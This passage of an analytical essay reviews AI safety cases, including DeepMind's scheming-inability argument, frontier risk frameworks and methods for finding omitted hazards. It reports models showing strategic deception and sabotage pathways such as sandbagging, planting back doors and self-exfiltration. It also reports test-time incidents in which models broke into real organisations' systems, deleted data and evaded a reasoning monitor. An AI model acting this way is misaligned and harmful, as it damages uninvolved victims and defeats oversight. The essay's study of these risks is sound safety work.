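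The last of these may be the most important. Whether a model is good enough at hiding its actions depends on how closely people check them. If Google halved the number of people checking its work, the model could become more dangerous while its test scores stayed the same. DeepMind's argument that the model is too weak to do harm (the infant robber in Clymer and colleagues' comparison) therefore also depends on oversight (the guards).

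The reviewers say they might have developed these points with more time, but the way they worked may also be part of the reason they didn't. Two of them each checked one branch of the argument claim by claim, then criticised each other's work. This is a good way to find a weak claim, but a doubt about what kind of argument it is doesn't belong to any one claim, so a structured review can lose track of it too.

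Other tests have since begun to address the model's inclinations. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when a more adversarial automated auditor ran them. These rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. Inclinations still matter, because a model that often tries to cause harm needs different precautions from an equally capable one that rarely does.

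### What the diagram helped outsiders find

The reviewers list 20 defeaters (stated reasons for doubt) and credit DeepMind with already noting ten of them. DeepMind's own doubts were mainly about how much stealth a model would need, how closely people would supervise it and whether the tests were good enough. The reviewers raised three defeaters against the claim that severe harm requires both capabilities, where DeepMind had listed none. DeepMind came close to listing one when it noted that a model with superhuman coding skills might cause harm without alerting anyone.

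We would expect this pattern if authors find it easier to criticise the branches they have drawn than to notice missing ones. But it comes from a single safety case, and the reviewers had their own reasons to look for missing branches.

The structure of the safety case helped the reviewers find what they did. DeepMind wrote down the claim that severe harm requires both capabilities, so the reviewers knew what a counter-example would look like. If the company had published only its test scores and a statement that the model was safe, outsiders could still have worried about accidents, but it would have been harder for them to show where the reasoning failed. The reviewers praise DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument and its weaknesses, and for publishing the tests.

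However, no second team reviewed the same case without the method, so we don't know what such a team would have missed. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped develop the method, and people tend to apply their own methods with care. The reviewers also followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe. That helps counter the bias of a safety case's authors, but it can lead reviewers to interpret every omission unfavourably.

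### Whether the case supported a decision

The reviewers judged the safety case as if DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy the model, but they acknowledge that it may have been only research. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case. However, in September 2025 Google's policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, described the thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and did not use them as explicit criteria for accepting risk. If the case was a research sketch, criticising it for having no hazard log is a bit like criticising the industrial press example for leaving out electric shock.

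Google's November 2025 report on its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, makes this defence less convincing. Google again said that it had no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk, but outside testers had found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges.

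Google therefore used the inability argument to discount a worrying result, in a report that found the model acceptable to deploy. Once a company relies on an argument this way, it is fair to hold the argument to a higher standard than a research sketch. The argument may not have determined Google's finding, and Google may have been right about the model.

DeepMind doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the review. Google has changed its approach in a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but this came out earlier in the same month as the review, so the published review can't have prompted it. The new version sets a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches it, Google will regularly assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. These assessments may consider the model's inclinations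 as well as its capabilities, along with Google's defences.

The policy now also sets out when Google will accept the risk from a model that has reached this level. Google can do so if its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. This addresses two points from the reviewers' first reading, because it considers the model's inclinations and treats safeguards as a separate part of the argument.

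Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers more ground than the earlier scheming case. Its chapter on loss of control includes threat models, a broad assessment with a section on key assumptions, and a separate assessment of the model's alignment. A reviewer can compare the key assumptions with how Google's staff use the model.

The original reasoning still applies to less capable models. The 2026 policy treats the risk from a model that reaches none of the capability levels as acceptable, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The policy covers only certain kinds of risk, and Google says its other safety practices deal with the rest. But a coding agent could cause the cloud outage in the reviewers' example without reaching any of the capability levels.

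## Which AI risks current safety arguments leave out

A cloud outage can fall outside Google's policy because of decisions Google made before it assessed any model. Anyone who writes an AI safety argument has to decide which kinds of risk to cover, how severe a harm must be to count, whether to argue about one model or many, and which stage of a model's lifecycle to examine. Each decision may be sensible, but a risk it excludes won't appear on any branch of the argument, however careful the rest is.

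### The list of categories

The version of Google's framework that DeepMind's reviewers studied tracked three categories of risk: misuse by people, the use of AI to speed up AI research, and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies several risks outside these categories, including combinations of misuse and misalignment. Suppose a criminal asks a scheming model to help break into a bank, and the model secretly leaves itself a way back in. Testers who study misuse would ask how much the model helps criminals, while those who study misalignment would ask whether it deceives its developer. Neither group has much reason to ask what the model might do to the bank for its own purposes.

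The framework also leaves out harm from plain mistakes and from interactions among many AI agents. DeepMind's researchers had written about both risks elsewhere, so a longer brainstorm would not have added them.

Other organisations group AI risks differently. The table compares Google's list with Anthropic's July 2026 list, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the European Union's Code of Practice.

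| Document | Risks it lists | Harm it is concerned with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misuse, AI research and development, misalignment | Incidents that significantly harm humanity, as a separate DeepMind paper puts it |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research and development | Existential threats, the destabilisation of global systems, and harms of similar severity |
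| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Large effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely |

Anthropic's list has no category for cyberattacks, although the other three documents cover them. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name that the company published in August. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone isn't catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. Anthropic does so to some extent by putting cyber safeguards on the models it releases. But if an argument has no branch for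 cyberattacks, its readers can't judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

A safety argument can exclude a risk through a definition as effectively as through a list. The August report doesn't count honest mistakes as misalignment, and its threat model explicitly leaves out AI that writes sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that carelessness can do the same damage as malice. An agent that accidentally corrupts the data for training the next model may harm safety research as much as one that sabotages it.

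Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends keeping the list of risks short. The company wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other harms to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. This division is reasonable because each added category needs its own experts, tests and thresholds. Anthropic must also explain in each risk report how it chose which threats to assess, so critics can at least dispute the criteria.

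Of the four documents, the EU's Code comes closest to requiring companies to examine risks that it doesn't list. A company that signs it has to assess the four named risks and also consider which broader types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, its model could cause on a large scale. As with a hazard log, though, a company that searches hard only gives itself more risks to assess and control.

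### The severity threshold

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its own policy and covers legal definitions in separate documents. An AI-enabled attack that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under California law but fall short of OpenAI's threshold and probably Anthropic's.

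These thresholds exclude harms that are small but frequent. Feakins and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, which can reinforce people's biases or harm them psychologically. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and each year one in 100,000 of them is seriously harmed because it agreed with their delusion. That is 10,000 people, more than many disasters harm. But each incident has one victim, so none reaches a threshold that applies to single incidents. Whether authors add up separate incidents can matter more than where they set the threshold.

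Developers can reply that ordinary harms are easier to correct, because users complain, journalists investigate, victims sue, and the company can change the model. A pandemic that began with an engineered virus would leave no second chance to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to study catastrophes in advance and with special care, but developers who call a system "safe" should still say which harms the word covers.

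DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that society hasn't agreed on a definition, so the company has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers. They are right, because nobody can test the safety case's claim without a stated scale. A reviewer who finds a way to cause $400 million of damage, for example, can't tell whether it contradicts the claim.

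A high threshold also excludes small events that could have served as warnings. For example, a list of only fatal accidents would have left out the duct rupture on Nimrod XV227 two years before the fire.

### One model at a time

Most AI safety arguments are about one model, or one company's models, but some harms appear only when many systems are considered together. Suppose 200 payment companies use the coding agent from the earlier example, and their engineers all gradually lose track of the code. Each company plans to send payments through a competitor if its own system fails, until it can repair it. Then the supplier withdraws the model. All 200 systems start to fail in the same month, so the competitors can't take the extra payments. Each of the 200 safety cases could have been sound if just one company had used the agent.

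*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction on a larger scale, between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure networks and economic shocks, which weaken society until it collapses after an event it would once have survived. Someone writing a safety argument who examines each disruption separately will find that none is catastrophic.

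In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI scheming against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, they need people less. A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens content. Each replacement of a person by a machine may be cheap, legal and harmless on its own, so no particular model does anything that its safety case ruled out.

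Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this process even if its slowness gave them time to notice it, because they would have to act through votes, markets and public debate, which the process would be weakening. The argument is speculative, and it depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere rather than making them more productive. But a safety case for one model can't confirm or rule out this risk, because its tests cover only that model, and the harm depends on how millions of people and organisations use many models.

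Developers can also fairly argue that they shouldn't have to answer for all this. An aircraft maker shows that its aircraft flies safely and leaves air traffic control to manage crowded skies. But nobody has a comparable job for AI, so a risk that every developer reasonably assigns to someone else may not be assigned to anyone.

OpenAI's framework excludes slow harms more directly. Its tracked categories include a severe harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. A slow loss of human influence might turn out to be irremediable, but it looks fixable at first, and people may not learn otherwise until it's too late to act.

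Anthropic's policy does consider other developers. Since February 2026, the company has stated that total risk depends on the whole industry, and that if it paused alone, less careful companies might set the pace of AI development. The policy therefore lets Anthropic justify a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it makes this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body.

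A company's argument that it adds little risk needs scrutiny because the total risk can still be high. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%. If one company stopped, the chance would fall to about 7.8%, so all five could publish careful, honest reports saying that each adds less than two percentage points.

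Some researchers have begun to examine several companies at once. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only the risk that the companies' own agents are misaligned.

A safety argument can also examine too small a unit within a single company. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how bad aims might spread between copies of a model in use. Testers usually examine a fresh copy, but after a month of work, later copies may be reading notes that hundreds of others have left in a shared memory, and bad aims could spread through those notes. Redwood Research found that, among company risk reports, only Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model had discussed this possibility.

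### The time window

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. In their comparison, an aircraft engine is safe because its makers took care over many design decisions, and the tests before release are only one part of the safety argument. They say AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because it did nothing bad in the final tests.

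The most important choices may come long before a company writes its safety case. A company might consider a new design in which the model reasons in a form that people can't read. The model could perform better, but the company would lose one of its main ways to catch a model planning something harmful. If the company writes the safety case just before release, it can only report that the reasoning is unreadable. Conlin and colleagues saw the same problem in refineries where risk assessments began after the refining company had chosen hydrofluoric acid.

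Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment, but noted that a company could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. Release is a natural time for a safety argument because the company has a finished model to test and a regulator can refuse the release. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since suggested separate safety cases for separate stages, such as initial training. Feakins and colleagues dislike this too, because it splits up stages that affect one another. A separate case for training still seems better than none, as long as somebody checks that the arguments fit together.

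A safety argument can also go out of date. DeepMind's reviewers report that when a model stays below Google's alert threshold, the company assumes that any models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below it too. This assumption is safest for abilities that improve slowly or by accident. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what observation would show that its safety case no longer held.

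A company may use a model heavily for internal work before releasing it to the public. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it carried out a new 24-hour review, but a task that runs for days is hard to reproduce in a test that short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

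Safety arguments can also leave out people who are neither staff nor ordinary customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, an argument that the filters protect the public product could have been entirely correct without covering those conversations.

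### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's sabotage reports are the most developed public attempt to cover more than deployment. The company's pilot report, published in October 2025, concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Much of the evidence was general, such as tests of the models' abilities and audits of their behaviour. Anthropic found this evidence reassuring but not sufficient, so it also analysed the most salient routes to sabotage one at a time.

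Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, also starts with general, property-based claims about the model. It argues that earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous aims, that the company's tests found none, and that the model was not capable enough to have undermined those tests. The pathways add a hazard-based part, as Bishop and colleagues recommended for nuclear software.

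Anthropic lists eight risk pathways in its wider risk report from the same month, and uses essentially the same list in August. A model could weaken safety research by quietly putting in less effort or by sabotaging particular projects. It could plant back doors in code or tamper with training data to help its successors. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage other AI developers or influence decisions in major governments.

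In August 2026, Anthropic also wrote down the claim that most authors leave unstated. Its report divides the total expected harm from misalignment into three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately.

The middle term is the risk of this kind that the threat models leave out. Under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", the company argues that this risk is low. Arguing the point is a real improvement on assuming it in a corner of a diagram, but the support is weak. It is largely that the company has thought carefully about how misalignment might play out.

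Mowshowitz disagrees with the claim and suggests a stricter standard. If a company lists eight dangers and designs its precautions around them, its success against those eight is weak evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. That success would be better evidence if the company had designed its precautions without using the list.

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports with access to unredacted versions and other internal material, access that DeepMind's reviewers never had. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and the review it published in March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. In the second review, it called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without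 a major incident.

In the pilot, by contrast, Anthropic had left out most of what it learned after Opus 4's release, so that it could apply the same argument to later models. An argument that works before release is more useful for deciding whether to release a model. But METR's remark suggests that by 2026 such an argument was not quite strong enough on its own.

In a separate review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR found that the section addressed the danger from AI that fully automates the company's research but left out the earlier stage, when AI could already speed the work up a great deal. If 50 researchers with AI can do the work of 500, the company hasn't fully automated its research, but the world has much less time to prepare for the next model. Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers part of this stage, because a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly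 due to automation also counts as crossing its threshold.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. It later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes each test as a capture-the-flag challenge with instructions saying that the model had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

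Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

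OpenAI had also disclosed, on 21 July, that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

A safety case about deployment could have remained true even while tests meant to provide evidence about risk were causing harm. The models in those tests ran without the safeguards that customers get, and the victims had never chosen to use the models.

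None of Anthropic's eight pathways describes this. The nearest is the one about a model copying itself to outside computers, but these models only pursued their assigned task. The pathways about harm to other organisations cover AI developers and governments, not a security company or the users of a software library. The February report has a section of about a page called "Other pathways", so Anthropic knew its list was incomplete. The August report, published two weeks after the first disclosure, includes isolated test environments among the company's protections and acknowledges that someone might misconfigure them, but it doesn't give this failure its own numbered pathway.

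DeepMind's reviewers, who were outsiders, came closer to identifying this risk. By April 2026, they had brainstormed several routes, including one in which a researcher mistakenly gives a model under test an open internet connection. Since a small group working part-time could think of this, its absence from the eight pathways is hard to attribute to bad luck.

METR's March review drew some confidence from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. An early version of the same model had already broken into real systems in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The January incident doesn't refute METR's remark, which was about the released model. But a lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence when nobody has searched the records.

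The low rate of incidents helps explain why Anthropic's usual tests did not reveal the risk. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents across six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of containing none. Anthropic then built a test that mixed signs of a real environment with signs of a simulation, and in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In this test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour had seemed rare because models seldom encountered this situation.

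The August report covers only misalignment, so it also matters whether these incidents were misalignment or mistakes. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The same event can therefore fall inside or outside a safety argument depending on what the model believed, and Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to form a view of that belief.

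The harm was far below any catastrophic threshold, and Anthropic stresses that the models never hid their actions or pursued goals of their own. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company, citing the incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company was right to do so, but it had argued that its list of pathways was sufficient, and events outside that list changed the conclusion.

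The incidents also come close to the test that Mowshowitz wanted, because Anthropic had not planned for them. When it checked its defences against the three incidents it had studied in depth, it found that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

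### Deliberate and accidental omissions

A company with limited time has to leave some risks out of its argument. When it does so deliberately, readers can usually find the risk named somewhere, with a reason that critics can dispute. Anthropic's exclusion of honest mistakes and OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be instantaneous or irremediable are examples. But a risk that falls between two categories, such as a criminal using a scheming model, may be left out without anyone having decided to exclude it, and then there is no reason for critics to examine.

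Outsiders can easily confuse a deliberate omission with an oversight. A company that forgot a risk can later say it had other priorities, and critics can call any exclusion they dislike a blind spot. The best evidence is what the company wrote beforehand. By that standard, Google's omission of risks from mistakes and interacting agents looks deliberate.

Companies may leave out some risks because they never looked for them, rather than because they gave them low priority. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of any systematic way to identify unknown risks, which fits what Mylius found.

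These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company might search thoroughly for risks but publish little about it, or publish an impressive procedure but not follow it. The percentages also depend on the criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so a score of 35% doesn't mean a framework covers 35% of the risks.

Even a well-explained decision to leave out a risk can become outdated when circumstances change. When models could barely help a beginner with hacking, it was reasonable to argue that cyberattacks were not catastrophic enough for their own category. A safety argument that still leaves them out needs a reason that holds for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

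## How reviewers can find what is missing

Reviewers who want to find missing risks should start looking for risks before they read the safety argument. The standard method starts with the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages that users of Goal Structuring Notation follow. Reviewers work out what the argument is, check the notation, check that the author has supplied enough detail, and only then criticise the reasoning. This order suits a search for weak claims, but by the fourth stage the reviewers have spent days with the author's list of hazards, and the fault tree experiments suggest that this makes it harder to think of others.

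An author can obscure a risk by leaving it off the list ("unlisted" in the table), misjudging it ("misjudged"), dividing its causes between branches ("combined"), or wording the top claim so that the risk doesn't count ("excluded"). The costs in the table are rough guesses for a system the size of the software company's coding agent.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Risks it can catch | Days of work |
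|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hazard lists | A description of the system, without the developer's argument | Two new lists of hazards | Unlisted, excluded | 4 |
| Written completeness claims | The developer's argument | One claim for each split, with its evidence or the word "none" | Unlisted, combined | 1–2 |
| A second division | The system description and the hazard log | Hazards with no place in the argument | Unlisted, combined | 2–3 |
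| Past incidents | Incident reports and operating records | Events the argument has no place for, and rates that contradict it | Unlisted, misjudged | 2–5 |
| Prompt lists | A standard or checklist | Questions the author hasn't answered | Unlisted, excluded | 1–2 |
| Comparison with another field | That field's guidance | Differences that need an explanation | Unlisted, excluded | 2–5 |
| Language models | The argument and the system description | Suggested doubts, many of them useless | Unlisted, misjudged | 1–2 |
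| Counter-case | Everything found so far | An argument that the system is unsafe | All four, especially combined | 10–20 |

The whole procedure would take one person about five to nine weeks, compared with roughly four months for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. A company with only two weeks should probably use the first three techniques, which are quick and target the risks that authors find hardest to see.

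### Listing hazards before reading the developer's list

Two reviewers each receive a description of what the coding agent can access, who uses it and what depends on it, and each lists what could go wrong. They don't see the hazard log, and they don't talk to each other until both have finished. It helps if they have different jobs, because a security engineer will think of stolen passwords, while someone who answers calls from shops will think of payments stopping on a Saturday. Each also writes down which harms ought to count, so that they can later compare those harms with the top claim.

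The description of the system is the weak point, because the developer usually writes it. If the description stops when code is merged, neither reviewer has much reason to ask who will repair the payment system two years later. Reviewers should therefore describe the system themselves, as DeepMind's reviewers did.

Reviewers can also use two independent lists to make a rough estimate of how many hazards both of them missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

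Suppose one reviewer finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's hazards. If that reviewer also found half of all the hazards there are, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is 30:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of hazards on both. Together the reviewers have found 25, so about 5 remain. This number is fragile. With 12 matches instead of 10, the estimate of what remains falls to 2, and with 8 matches it rises to about 10. Someone has to decide whether "stolen password" and "leaked login" are the same hazard, and a few such decisions can change the answer a lot.

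The estimate also tends to be too low, because reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the agent has 60 hazards, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 obscure ones. On average, each reviewer lists 22 hazards, and 16.6 are on both lists. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29. Together the reviewers have found about 27, so they would conclude that about 2 remain, when about 33 do. The obvious hazards produce nearly all the matches, and the formula treats the obscure ones as equally easy to find.

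When reviewers deliberately look in different places, they find fewer of the same hazards, so the estimated total comes out too high. For the two workshops at the blood-clot clinic, the formula gives a total of at least 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146 risks, but the real total might be smaller because the workshops used different methods. A large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

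### Writing out what each split assumes

The reviewers now read the argument. Wherever the author divides a claim, they write down the sentence that has to be true for the division to work. For the company's hazard log, it would be "The agent can cause serious harm only through these five hazards." They write the evidence for that sentence next to it, or "none" if there isn't any.

In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby asks how anyone can know that they have found all the hazards. He answers that hazard analysis provides the evidence, which consists of a description of the method and of how diligently people applied it. The company's log does record its methods, and each of the five hazards came from a different one. If no method found a hazard that another had also found, that suggests the search has barely begun.

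Written completeness claims also let reviewers check the logic of a split. In their 2026 study of a fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues claim that a coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in three months. They allow half of that for harm involving human malice. The other half is for harm without malice, which they divide equally between scheming by the AI and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. They add a side-claim that every harm scenario goes to exactly one branch, so the probabilities can be added.

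Dividing causes into "with malice or without" covers every case, but dividing them into "scheming or mistakes" can leave some out. When the payment system stopped for a week, the agent hadn't schemed and every change it made was correct. Someone could call the managers' decision to rely on the agent a mistake, but a team analysing mistakes by a coding agent would probably look at its code. Renaming the "mistakes" branch "any cause other than scheming" would close the logical gap, but someone would still have to work out what belongs there.

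Barrett and colleagues did attach a defeater to the side-claim, but it covers scenarios that fit two branches and leaves out those that fit none. They came closer to addressing the missing scenarios with another of their 18 defeaters, which is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. They rated it highly severe and thought that neither more evidence nor better arguments could resolve it.

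The technique takes a few minutes per split, and it fails when authors do it mechanically, for example by pasting "this list is complete" under 40 splits without thinking about any of them. A reviewer can discourage this by asking the author for the most plausible scenario that would make each claim false. Adding a second sentence, "and no two of these can combine to cause harm", extends the check to interactions.

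### Dividing the system a second way

Next, the reviewers divide the system in a way the developer didn't, and look for each part in the original argument. The company divided its argument by hazard, so a reviewer might instead go through the stages of the agent's working life.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Place in the hazard log |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the agent | Its test environment shares a password with the customer database | Shared password |
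| Giving it a task | A file it reads contains an attacker's hidden instructions | Partly under back doors, but that row assumes the agent acts for its own reasons |
| Writing code | It makes an honest mistake that looks correct | None |
| Reviewing changes | Engineers can't keep up, or they trust a misleading summary | Too many changes; misleading summary |
| Merging changes | The security scanner is offline | Scanner offline |
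| Updating the model | The supplier changes the model after the company has tested it | None |
| Repairing faults | Engineers no longer understand the code | None |
| Ending the contract | The supplier withdraws the model | None |

Four of the eight stages have no place in the log. Reviewers should also map the log onto the new table, because the table can have gaps too. This one has no entry for an agent that deliberately inserts a back door.

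The entries without a place are also a good starting point for finding combinations. Four entries make only six pairs, which a reviewer can go through in an hour. One pair, engineers who no longer understand the code and a supplier that withdraws the model, causes the week-long payment failure.

The example makes the technique look better than it is, since anyone who already knows about that failure will fill in the last two rows easily. A reviewer who didn't know would at least have to write something in the last row, because every contract ends. But a second division can have the same limited scope as the first. All eight stages concern one company, so the table doesn't show that 200 payment companies might lose the same model in the same month. Dividing by supplier, or by who gets hurt, would be more likely to reveal that.

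### Past incidents and prompt lists

For each past incident, reviewers can ask which branch of the argument would have covered it and what likelihood the argument gave it. The second question catches misjudged risks. On the Nimrod, checking the maintenance records would have exposed the error in the safety case's fuel leak rate.

Incidents involving similar systems can reveal unlisted risks. Barrett and colleagues mention recent incidents in which OpenAI models deleted the contents of hard disks. The software company's log has no row for an agent that accidentally deletes files it is allowed to change.

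The fairest test uses incidents that happened after the author finished, because the author can't have shaped the argument around them. Suppose other companies have reported 20 incidents with coding agents since the company wrote its log, and 14 fit one of its rows. Then the log misses about 30% of reported incidents. With only 20 incidents, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, but even 12% is too much to ignore. This method works badly for slow harms, such as engineers gradually forgetting how a server works, because engineers don't file incident reports about them.

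Reviewers can use prompt lists, which collect what other people have overlooked. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, contains long lists of topics to consider in a safety case, along with common pitfalls. The author may decide that a topic is irrelevant, but a reviewer can ask why and dispute the reason. The prompts about maintenance and later changes to the product are still quite useful for a coding agent, though those about sensors in heavy rain don't apply.

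*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a more general list, made by sorting doubts found in publicly available safety cases. It is unknown whether the list helps reviewers, since the paper leaves user studies to later research. The list is also based on doubts that somebody had already thought of.

Some of the best prompts concern the argument itself. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking, "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" This question is meant to find excluded risks, which a list of hazards seldom reveals. They also suggest applying guide words to each claim, as a HAZOP team does to each pipe. If the claim is that engineers read the agent's code for logins and payments, "less" prompts reviewers to consider whether the engineers skim it, and "other than" whether the harm comes through other code, such as the code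 for discounts.

Reviewers should make their own lists before using prompt lists. Otherwise the prompts will narrow their attention, just as reading the hazard log first would have. Authors also learn to write a sentence for each prompt, so a reviewer who only counts the answers will miss the poor ones.

### Comparing the argument with another field

Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case with established practice elsewhere, which they call an external coherence check. They list the points of agreement and the "surprises", which are differences that need explaining.

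The robotics company had inherited DeepMind's inability argument. The team compared it with ordinary safety engineering, in which people first list hazards and risk pathways and often build the argument on that list. The inherited argument had no such list.

The new safety case fills this gap by separating two ways scheming could cause harm. Harmful code could reach people through the robots, or the agent could act directly on the company's own systems. For the first pathway, the safety case adds physical limits that no software can override, and checks on code before it merges. One check looks for attacks spread across several changes that each seem harmless. In another, two people review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation of it. None of these controls has been implemented yet, and the evidence for them is still "to be gathered".

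The comparison probably contributed less to this than it seems to have. The team had analysed risk pathways in step 5 of its project, before making the comparison in step 10, and its leader had already led the review that criticised DeepMind's argument on the same point. The comparison did add an explanation of why the gap mattered to safety engineers.

A second comparison was more productive. Because a scheming AI is somewhat like a disloyal employee, the team compared its safety case with guidance on such employees from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. The safety case didn't consider that the AI might influence staff, make a malicious employee more skilled, or give an outsider access to the company's data. It also paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets. The team had assigned deliberate misuse to a separate safety case, and acknowledged that in a real project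 this might mean it had chosen the wrong pathways to study. The team didn't have time to follow up these findings.

The field a reviewer uses for comparison strongly affects which risks they notice. Guidance on disloyal employees leads a reviewer to think about betrayal. Aviation would be a better comparison for the slow loss of understanding, because it has seen pilots lose their manual skills when the autopilot does most of the flying.

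### Defeaters and counter-cases

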